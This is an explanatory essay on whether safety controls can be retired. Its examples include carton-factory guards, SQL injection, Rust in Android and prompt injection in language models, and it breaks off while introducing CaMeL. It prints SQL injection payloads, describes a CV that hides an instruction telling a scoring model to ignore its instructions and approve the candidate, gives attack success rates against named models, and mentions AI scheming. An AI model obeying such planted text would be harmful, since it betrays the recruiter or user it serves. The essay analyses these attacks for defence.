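# When safety controls can be retired and when they must be kept

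## Hazards, controls and what it means to retire a control

A safety control is any measure that removes a source of harm or makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a design feature, a device, a rule or an inspection. People sometimes keep a control after the danger it was introduced for has gone. They also make the opposite mistake, removing a control that works so well that nobody remembers the danger. People who write fire codes, regulate nuclear plants, run vaccination programmes or maintain software have all had to tell these two situations apart, and developers of advanced AI systems now have to do the same.

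### The basic terms

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. ISO, the international standards body for industry in general, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, wrote it for committees that draft safety standards.

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Suppose a machine in a carton factory trims cardboard with a spinning blade, and a hinged metal guard keeps the operator's hands away from it. The blade is the hazard, even when the guard is on or the room is empty.

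Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is (such as the cover springing open), and whether the person can still avoid or limit the injury. A blade spinning in a locked, empty room is still the same hazard, but it carries almost no risk because nobody is exposed to it.

The guard is a control. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction measure", which covers training and supervision as well as hardware. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For example, the guard's hinge can wear out, an operator can prop the guard open, and a mechanic has to reach inside. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main standard on machine design, distinguishes the residual risk left after the designer's measures from the smaller risk left after the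 user adds measures such as training.

Irreducible risk is risk that no available measure can bring to zero while the activity continues. Guide 51 has no term for it. Residual risk, by contrast, depends on which controls the factory chose, and a better guard reduces it. The risk from the trimming blade may not be irreducible, since the factory could buy its card already cut to size. A butcher who feeds meat to a band saw by hand has no such option. He can make the saw much less dangerous, but some risk remains because the saw must still be able to cut flesh.

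ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given context. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They recommend calling a safety helmet a "protective helmet" so that the name doesn't imply such a guarantee.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank controls by how well they expect them to work. The best-known ranking, the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels. The top level is elimination, such as buying pre-cut card and removing the blade. The second is substitution, such as replacing the blade with a press that punches the card into shape. NIOSH advises comparing a substitute's new risks with the old ones, and a press can crush a finger. The third level is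 engineering controls, such as the guard. The fourth is administrative controls, such as a rule that operators stop the machine before they clear a jam. The last is personal protective equipment, such as cut-resistant gloves.

Guide 51 has a shorter ranking with the same logic: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They are ranked this way because protective features that belong to the machine itself tend to stay effective, whereas even well-designed guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. According to ISO's draft, people are tempted to defeat a guard when it slows production, is awkward to use, or prevents some task altogether.

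Elimination differs in kind from the controls below it because it removes the hazard, while they leave a risk that can grow as conditions change. Suppose that an operator's hand goes towards the blade 1,000 times a year, that the guard is open or broken on one occasion in 500, and that the operator fails to pull back half the time. These invented figures give one cut a year. A guard ten times as reliable reduces that to one cut in ten years, but if the factory then doubles its output, and jams double with it, the rate rises to one cut in five years. Any of these figures can change without anyone altering the guard, because staff leave, parts wear and managers speed up the line. If the blade is removed, it can't cut anyone, however much the factory produces. NIOSH prefers elimination "because no exposure can occur".

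The same arithmetic explains why a clean record is weak evidence for removing a guard. Ten years without a cut are evidence about the blade with its guard on. ISO/IEC warn that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low. The SLAC accelerator laboratory in California deals with this by choosing controls according to the unmitigated risk, meaning the risk if the controls failed (*Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements*, 2024).

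The term "inherently safe design" can be misleading because Guide 51 applies it both to design changes that eliminate a hazard and to those that only reduce the risk. Slowing a blade, for example, counts as inherently safe design even though the blade can still cut someone. A measure can therefore belong to the highest category in Guide 51's ranking without eliminating the hazard.

A hazard is closed, by contrast, when a design change has made it unable to cause the harm under stated assumptions. The part that posed the hazard can stay. For example, ISO's draft describes how a designer can avoid a crushing hazard by narrowing the gap between two moving parts until no part of the body fits in. Whether this closes the hazard depends on whose body is assumed, because a gap too narrow for an adult's finger may admit a child's.

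### The same terms applied to frontier AI

Two 2026 papers apply this vocabulary to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) take their definitions of hazard, hazardous event and risk from Guide 51. They suggest that a hazardous event corresponds to what AI researchers call a threat model, an account of how a system could cause damage. They also distinguish eliminating hazards from reducing risk, and expect that developers will often have to settle for reducing risk.

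Their worked example is a language model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ability comes from the model's training text, and they think there is too much of that text to design the ability out completely. Developers can then train the model to refuse, using human ratings of its answers. Because this works imperfectly, developers add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains. That person may also have to accept that training on human ratings can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

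Feakins and colleagues class a much-cited result in the same way. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is a large reduction in risk, but the hazard is still open, and the developer has to accept the residual risk or work on it further.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses Guide 51's ranking to order AI safeguards. Measures on the training data come first because they resemble inherently safe design, followed by measures on the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem. In the carton factory example, filtering weapons research out of the training text is like trying to build the machine without a blade, and teaching the model to refuse is like adding a guard. People do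 get round such guards. The paper cites a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers.

It is less clear whether data filtering removes the hazard itself. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering may leave a model robustly lacking knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Feakins and colleagues, however, take the view that weapons-related ability cannot be wholly designed out. Their example is an illustration, not an experiment, and the evidence on the other side is still early.

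Machine unlearning shows why measures must be classified correctly. The technique alters a trained model with the aim of deleting a capability. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing methods suppress the capability in most situations, but determined users can restore it through clever prompting or further training. Unlearning is therefore a guard, and a developer who classifies it as elimination will wrongly think the hazard is gone. Ziosi and colleagues worry that fragile or reversible measures create unjustified confidence, and that developers release models because of it.

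### Five meanings of "retiring" a control

Strictly, retiring a control means ending the duty to keep it, because its hazard is closed or no longer matters. In practice, people use the word for five different decisions. People who argue about whether to retire a control often have different decisions in mind.

The simplest way to retire a control is to abolish it. The factory takes out the blade, scraps the guard and deletes the guard from its inspection list. Abolition can also make sense where a hazard remains but is trivial. SLAC, for example, requires no additional controls if the unmitigated risk is extremely low.

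If four of a factory's ten machines still have blades, the factory cannot abolish its rule on guards, but it can narrow the rule to machines with blades. This exempts the other six, though somebody has to check which machines qualify. Guide 51 already limits the duty in this way, requiring guards only where design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough.

Replacement is different because the hazard is still there. The factory might swap the metal cover for a light beam that stops the blade when a hand interrupts the beam. It still has a duty to control the blade after removing the cover. SLAC allows changes to a control only after a review confirms that the required level of safety will be maintained.

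Downgrading leaves the guard on the machine but lowers its status. SLAC distinguishes "credited" controls, whose failure may cause death or permanent injury, from "defense-in-depth" controls, which add further layers of protection. A credited control needs a named owner, an independent review before it enters service, and tests at set intervals. A defense-in-depth control has lighter requirements, but someone must still check periodically that it works. If the factory moved the blade deep inside the machine, out of anyone's normal reach, the old cover might move from credited to defense-in-depth. SLAC keeps the credited category small so that staff can give close attention to the controls that matter most for safety.

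Finally, the factory can put a control on standby. It removes the blade but keeps the mounting in case the supply of pre-cut card stops, and it stores the guard with an instruction that nobody may refit the blade without the guard. That instruction is a reinstatement trigger, a condition set in advance for bringing a retired control back. Standby takes more work than abolition because someone must maintain the guard and remember why it was kept.

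### Two positions

Many engineers hold that good design eliminates hazards and that the controls for those hazards should then be retired. ISO's draft supports them, noting that designers can eliminate a hazard, and so avoid the need for safeguards, only at the design stage. On this view, a guard kept after its hazard is gone takes up inspection time and may create new hazards, which is why ISO tells designers to check for new hazards whenever they add a measure. People also learn from such guards to treat guards in general as a formality. ISO/IEC make a similar point about instructions, where unnecessary information lowers the value of the information that users need.

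The opposing position is that safety work never ends. Feakins and colleagues argue for it from the practice of aerospace, nuclear and military engineering, where a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, continues from early development until the system goes out of service. They argue that testing cannot stop once a developer has made a convincing case for release. ISO/IEC Guide 51 also supports this position. It states that all products include hazards and so carry some residual risk, and that the tolerable level of risk needs review as technology and knowledge advance. Machines also change after delivery. ISO's draft now covers remote software updates and lists unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI as one way a machine can malfunction.

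The two sides partly misunderstand each other, because one is talking about a single hazard and the other about a whole product. The carton machine no longer needs a blade guard once its blade is gone, but work on the machine's safety never ends, because it still has a motor, a belt and a power supply.

Each position is right about some hazards. Those who want controls to end are right about the carton machine, because once the card arrives pre-cut, keeping the guard out of general caution would protect nobody. The butcher's saw does need the continuous work that the other side calls for, and so does an AI model that still has a dangerous ability and has only learned to refuse requests for it. Either view can be applied to the wrong hazard, but removing the guard from a live blade is a much worse error than keeping a guard that is no longer needed.

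Deciding whether to retire a control has to start with the hazard. The first step is to test whether a design change has closed the hazard, and under what assumptions. If it has not, the next step is to establish whether any available measure could close it or whether the risk is irreducible. If the hazard is closed, the body that wrote the rule must change it, and those who run the activity must stop using the control while watching for the hazard's return. An irreducible risk must be managed for as long as the activity lasts. Neither conclusion is permanent when a system's capabilities keep growing, as they do in AI. Developers of such systems have to decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a safeguard and what evidence would justify restoring it.

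## Judging whether engineering has closed a hazard

A hazard that has become very rare looks, from day to day, much like one that has gone. Engineers and managers therefore claim closure too easily, and four questions help to check the claim:

1. Does the design exclude the harm for every input, or does it only make the harm rarer?
2. On which assumptions does that rest?
3. Is the old, unsafe version still in use anywhere?
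4. Could someone undo the change?

An input is anything that reaches the design from outside, such as a hand, a sheet of card or a line of typed text. In the carton factory, removing the blade means that it can't cut any hand, assuming the supplier keeps delivering card cut to size. But the old machine may still be running at another site, or the factory may have sold it second-hand. If the blade's mounting is still in place, a fitter could put the blade back in an afternoon.

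Some control has to stay if the design only makes the harm rarer, because the hazard is still open. If the design makes the harm impossible, where the control can end and what somebody has to keep watching depend on the design's assumptions, which old versions remain, and how easily the change can be undone.

Software is a good place to try the test because engineers can often work out what a program will do with any input, and public databases record the cases where they got it wrong.

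### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL, a language whose commands are ordinary text. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) how an innocent-looking field can let an attacker copy or alter a whole database. The attack has been around for nearly 30 years.

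Suppose a shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. The programmer writes a query with a gap in it, and the program pastes whatever the customer types into the gap. When Ana enters her address, the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

The quotation marks show where the data begins and ends, and the database returns Ana's orders. An attacker now types `x' OR '1'='1` into the same box. The program pastes that in too:

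`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the data early, so the database treats the rest of the attacker's text as part of the command. The database then returns every order where the email address is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker receives the orders of every customer. The database worked correctly, and the fault is in the program, which joined the command and the data into one piece of text, so the database could not tell them apart.

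A programmer can filter the input, for instance by deleting quotation marks. This stops the attack above, but it also breaks the search for anyone whose address contains an apostrophe. It does nothing where the query expects a number, because numbers in SQL are written without quotation marks. An attacker who types `1042 OR 1=1` into a box for order numbers gets the same result. If the programmer also blocks the word OR, the attacker can look for a condition that does not use it. Each new rule makes a successful attack rarer but does not close the hazard.

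A parameterised query works differently. The program first sends the command by itself, with a placeholder where the data will go:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database first parses this text and fixes its structure as a comparison of the email column with a single value. The program then sends what the customer typed, which can no longer change the command. If the attacker types the same string as before, the database searches for a customer whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. David C says that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction, "regardless of the input". That conclusion follows from the order in which the database does its work, so reaching it doesn't require a list of possible attacks.

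The conclusion holds only if programmers use a placeholder for every piece of outside data in every query, since a single lapse is enough for an attacker. The software library that talks to the database must also send each value separately from the query text. Some libraries only imitate this by inserting the value into the text and neutralising its quotation marks.

A placeholder can also stand only for a value, not for a column name, which is part of the command itself. A visitor who sorts orders by date or by price is choosing a column, so programmers are tempted to go back to pasting. The public vulnerability database GCVE lists a critical SQL injection flaw of this type from February 2026, in the sorting clause of FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program. The safe method is to check the visitor's choice against a fixed list of permitted columns and build the command only from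 the program's own copy of the name.

### Why SQL injection persists

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults, so websites now rarely have the flaw. But MITRE's ranking of weaknesses in newly reported vulnerabilities, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, used 39,080 vulnerability records published between June 2024 and June 2025. It multiplied a score for how often each weakness occurred by a score for its average severity (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025).

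MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 on the previous year. Security researcher Scott Helme counted 3,758 in the data behind the ranking, close to one record in ten. His count is approximate because his figures differ slightly from MITRE's. GCVE's database holds more than 28,600 SQL injection records in all.

These totals depend partly on how people search for flaws and how they label them. MITRE attributes some of the rise to growth in vulnerability records of every kind and to changes in its own scoring and source data. Two firms that specialise in plug-ins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, were among the largest sources of new records in 2025, according to an analysis by Jerry Gamblin reported in The Stack. Searching has intensified since then, and some of the people looking now use AI. Monthly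 disclosures of all vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

A count of records also doesn't reflect how widely each program is used. A flaw in a plug-in adds one to the total whether the plug-in runs on 200 websites or a million. David C may therefore be right about the typical website while MITRE is right that the weakness is still common across software as a whole. The hazard is not closed, because programmers are still releasing programs with the flaw long after the remedy became standard.

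The remedy is also easy to undo. A query built by pasting in outside text is still valid SQL, so a programmer in a hurry can bring the hazard back with one line, and the program will pass any test that uses only ordinary customers' data. A company can make this harder by giving its programmers a database library that rejects commands assembled from outside text. Google (2024) uses the name Safe Coding for the general approach of building the safety rule into the language and tools so that programmers can no longer make the mistake by accident.

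### Memory-safe languages

The best-measured example of this approach concerns errors in how programs use memory. Suppose a C or C++ program sets aside room for 100 characters and then receives 120. Unless the programmer remembered to check the length, the last 20 can overwrite whatever lies next in memory. An attacker who chooses those 20 characters carefully may be able to run their own code on the device. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, one of several kinds of memory error.

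Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent these errors by design. Rust's compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that breaks its rules for handling memory. If the compiler cannot check a length in advance, the program checks it while running and stops before writing past the end.

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. In that year memory errors accounted for 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24 per cent, against an industry norm that Google puts at 70 per cent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that Android's share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. That figure was provisional because it was published in November, though Vander Stoep expected little change.

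A share can fall because other kinds of flaw multiply, so the absolute numbers also matter. Google (2022) counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, and Google projected 36 for 2024 based on 27 found by September. Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and it was also improving the safety of its older code during the same years.

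Its explanation is still plausible, and it accounts for why vulnerabilities fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google left the old code in place and relied on vulnerabilities becoming scarcer as code ages, because people find and fix them. Once programmers stop adding new flaws, the total therefore falls. If a vulnerability survives for L years on average, the fraction still present after t years is e^(−t/L). Google's simulation of a code base like Android's uses an average of 2.5 years. After five years the fraction is e^(−2), or about 0.135, so five-year-old code is about 7.4 times less dense in vulnerabilities than new code. With the longer lifetimes that an academic study measured in open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

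This is a large reduction in risk, but a curve of that shape never reaches zero, and it falls only while people keep searching for flaws and fixing them, so the hazard in the old code is still open. In November 2026 Google patched a critical buffer overflow in the part of Android that makes preview images. An attacker could exploit it without the owner touching the phone. The faulty file has a copyright notice from 2017, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), though nobody has established when the flaw entered the code.

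Google's own Android programmers are also still adding code in C++, which isn't memory-safe. In the first three quarters of 2025, they added only slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines.

Rust also allows exceptions, because an operating system has to communicate with hardware and older code in ways the compiler cannot verify. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which lifts some of the checks. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Critics have argued that this undermines the whole case for the language, and the claim that Rust excludes memory errors does assume that programmers have written these blocks correctly.

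That assumption failed once in 2025. Google's programmers found a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-handling component written in Rust, and fixed it before any public release. From this case, Vander Stoep estimates one flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. But if 50 more flaws were still hidden there, the density would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the older figure. The critics' argument about unsafe blocks also looks weak. Four per cent of 5 million lines is 200,000, and if those lines were as faulty as C or C++, they would contain about 200 memory flaws, whereas Google has found one.

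Even so, the CrabbyAVIF flaw is a good argument against removing the older defences yet. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which are empty areas that the program may not write to. Google found in its review that these would have made the flaw impossible to exploit. They also turned a silent error into a visible crash, which helped programmers identify the flaw. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, and Google is still working with manufacturers to make it mandatory. Vander Stoep hopes that safer code will one day let Android recover some of the performance lost to such defences. In 2024 Google said it had no definitive answer about the future role of these defences.

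### How much a clean record can prove

Before Google turned to prevention, it relied heavily on testing. One form, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs and records which ones make it misbehave. Google (2024) credits OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software, with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities, since fixed, across 850 projects. But a test that finds no vulnerabilities does not show that none remain, since researchers have kept discovering them in code that others had fuzzed extensively.

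Statistics gives a precise answer for the simplest case. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

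p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, and more than a billion to bring it down to one a year.

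The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system does not change between the test and the use. These assumptions can be reasonable for a machine part that wears predictably, but neither is safe when someone is trying to make the system fail.

The shop tests its filter, which deletes quotation marks, on 3,000 genuine order numbers and finds no problems. The shop correctly concludes from the 3/n rule that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 genuine order numbers should cause trouble. An attacker then types `1042 OR 1=1`, which no customer would ever enter, and gets past the filter. The filter fails 100 per cent of the time against this input, whether he enters it again or passes it on to others. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over the kinds of input the shop tested, and his input was not one of them, so testing another million genuine order numbers would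 not have revealed the problem.

Random inputs are a better test than genuine ones, but an attacker still has the advantage. If only one string of eight lower-case letters and digits triggers a flaw, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, because there are about 2.8 trillion such strings. Someone who has read the code can type it at the first attempt. Attackers can also work backwards from a flaw's patch to an input that exploits it, and Cybernews warned after the November 2026 update that AI makes this relatively quick.

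A company can hire skilled people to attack its system. If they fail, that is better evidence that the hazard is closed than a run of ordinary inputs handled safely. It still does not give a failure rate, because the next attacker may know something they didn't. David C makes a similar point about filters against prompt injection, an attack in which a language model wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction, since an attacker can rephrase that text in endless ways.

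A parameterised query doesn't need such a run of trials, because the argument for its safety covers all inputs. Testing is still useful for checking the assumptions, for example that the library sends values separately from the query text and that no query in the program still has values pasted into its text.

### Two common errors

People who skip these checks often mistake a low number of incidents for closure. SQL injection, for example, is second in MITRE's main list of weaknesses but is not among the ten most exploited. MITRE counts only four SQL injection entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A manager who saw only the catalogue might conclude that the problem was nearly over.

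MITRE (2025) suggests several reasons for such gaps between the two lists, including how easily scanning tools find a type of flaw, how useful it is to attackers, and how readily defenders can detect that someone has exploited it. None of these concerns whether a design excludes the harm, and all of them can change while the software stays the same. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

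The other error is to assume that a hazard closed in new products is closed everywhere. Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser, was first in MITRE's ranking in both 2024 and 2025, and Helme found that it had never been lower than fourth in any edition back to 2010. Google wrote in 2024 that Safe Coding had already had remarkable success in eliminating the flaw, but that may well be true only of software built with Google's own tools.

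Even in a new product, engineering may close a hazard in only one part. The modem in Google's Pixel 10 phone has a new component, written in Rust, that reads DNS messages, which tell a device the network address behind a name. According to Jacobs, in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, malicious DNS messages now meet Rust's protections before they can reach the older code. The rest of the modem still runs tens of megabytes of firmware, mostly in C and C++, and Google's researchers had already catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in modems of the same family. An accurate claim of closure would therefore cover only memory errors in reading DNS messages on the Pixel 10, and could justify retiring only an equally narrow control.

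Old versions can outlast their replacements by many years, as flammable nitrate film did in archives after manufacturers switched to a safer material. Outdated phones stay in use for less time, but there are many more of them. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most of the new code was memory-safe. Google no longer supplies security fixes for it, and by November 2026 about 43.6 per cent of active Android devices were running that version or an older one. If a phone network dropped a filter against malicious messages because the latest phones no longer needed it, owners of those devices would lose that protection and receive no update to replace it.

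## Recognising a risk that cannot be removed

Some hazards may remain only because the engineering needs to be better. For example, a website that pastes its customers' text into SQL queries is unsafe because nobody has rewritten the queries. Other hazards remain however much work people put in, usually for one or more of four reasons. What makes the activity dangerous may also make it useful, an adversary may adapt to the controls, there may be too many possible inputs to list, or people may not yet know that the hazard exists.

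### Why some risks persist

Nuclear fuel, like a butcher's saw, is dangerous because of the same property that makes it useful. Its atoms release heat when they split, and the fragments are intensely radioactive. The operator can shield and cool the fuel, but fuel whose atoms could not split would produce no power. Some knowledge is "dual-use" in the same way. If a vaccine researcher can use a language model to learn how a flu virus becomes able to spread between mammals, a terrorist can use it to learn the same thing.

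Unlike a worn machine part, an attacker looks for ways past a safety control. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers who trained small language models to resist prompt injection. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had picked those 40 tasks for being ones where simple attacks worked on an unprotected model. Still, adaptive testing, in which the tester adjusts to the defence, has defeated many published defences.

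Some inputs are too numerous to check one by one. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word messages, and although most are nonsense, the rest are still too many to check individually. A designer therefore needs an argument that covers them all, such as the one a parameterised query provides for SQL. Such an argument is hard to find for ordinary language because the same words can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. For example, "Please approve this application" is normal in a letter to a committee, but it may be an attempt to take over a language model if it appears in a CV the model is about to score.

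A hazard can also persist because nobody has noticed it. According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, when developers had already been selling access to language models for about two years. A team listing its product's hazards in 2021 would probably have left out prompt injection, and the list would have looked complete.

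### Impossible, unsolved or too costly

When people say that a risk cannot be removed, they may mean that removing it is impossible in principle, that nobody knows how to do it, or that the known way costs too much.

It is impossible in principle to make a blade that cuts beef but could not cut a hand. Sometimes a mathematical proof establishes that kind of impossibility, and its conclusion holds as long as its assumptions do. Further effort to remove the risk is wasted unless it changes one of those assumptions.

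Saying that no known method removes a risk is a weaker claim than saying that the risk cannot be removed, because somebody may find a method next year. For example, operating system developers had few practical alternatives to C and C++, which are prone to memory errors, until Rust matured. An organisation that manages a risk because it knows of no way to remove it has to keep up with the research.

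A measure that would remove a risk can also exist but be more burdensome than people will accept. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports a consensus among experts that the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using language models, which it says is no longer really possible. A risk can be irreducible even if stopping the activity would end it, but not if a burdensome measure would remove it while the activity continued. Whoever rejects such a measure has chosen to keep the risk, and should be able to state what burden they declined to accept.

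### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

Prompt injection is a good test of these distinctions because experts have made all three claims about it. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV's text. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

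A parameterised query keeps the two apart, but David C argues that a language model has no equivalent. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the most likely next token. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence both affect that prediction, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them.

Developers try to make the model separate instructions from data. They mark which text comes from outside, train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, and run separate programs that look for attacks. David C describes these measures as laying the idea of data and instructions over a technology that does not distinguish between them. He recommends some of them because they make successful attacks rarer, but he warns buyers against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

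David C prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program with more powers than its user, who tricks it into misusing them. Suppose a print server can open every file in an office, and a clerk asks it to print the payroll, which he is not allowed to read. The usual remedy is to make the server check the clerk's permissions before it prints. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he sees no comparable remedy inside the model.

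He therefore advises limiting what a deceived model can do. A designer should assume that an attacker who deceives the model can directly use every tool connected to it, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just opened a stranger's email could draft a reply for its owner but could not search the owner's files. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

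David C also recommends detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. If an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

His argument is convincing for current models, but it is not a proof. He writes at one point that the risk can't be mitigated and at another that there is "a good chance" it never will be properly mitigated. The second wording fits the evidence better, since someone may yet design a model with a separate channel for data. Even then, part of the problem would remain, because the recruiter wants the CV to influence the model's answer. The designer has to let the CV's content count as evidence about the candidate without letting it change the task, and the difference between the two is often unclear in ordinary language.

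### What developers say and what their tests measure

Developers have mostly accepted that the risk of prompt injection will remain. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk in practice (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). Anthropic had cut the success rate of attacks on its own browser agent to about 1 per cent, but that was still a meaningful risk according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

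By July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had called the new Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that there had been real progress, but wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case.

The measurements come largely from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. One lesson from them is that the number of attempts matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to a single strong attack 4.7 per cent of the time, but to an attacker with ten attempts 33.6 per cent of the time and to one with 100 attempts 63 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same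 independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured figure for 100 attempts is much lower, which suggests that attempts almost always fail in some situations and soon succeed in others.

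The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

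Later models do much better. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's public tracker has the most recent figures, also for 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3 per cent, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 per cent. A company's choice of model can therefore change this risk about fortyfold.

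Opus 5 also recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the problem might be over. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on such a test is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

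Even a low success rate matters when an attack reaches many agents. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, reported that 0.5 per cent of attempts to hijack its browser agent succeeded with safeguards on. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker who planted hostile text where 10,000 such agents would read it could expect to hijack about 50. The tests support the claim that the risk has fallen steeply in the best models, but not the claim that anyone has eliminated it.

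### Closing attack paths by design

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took a different approach with CaMeL, a system that leaves the language model as easy to confuse as before but restricts what can happen as a result. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the system, clearly explains how CaMeL works.

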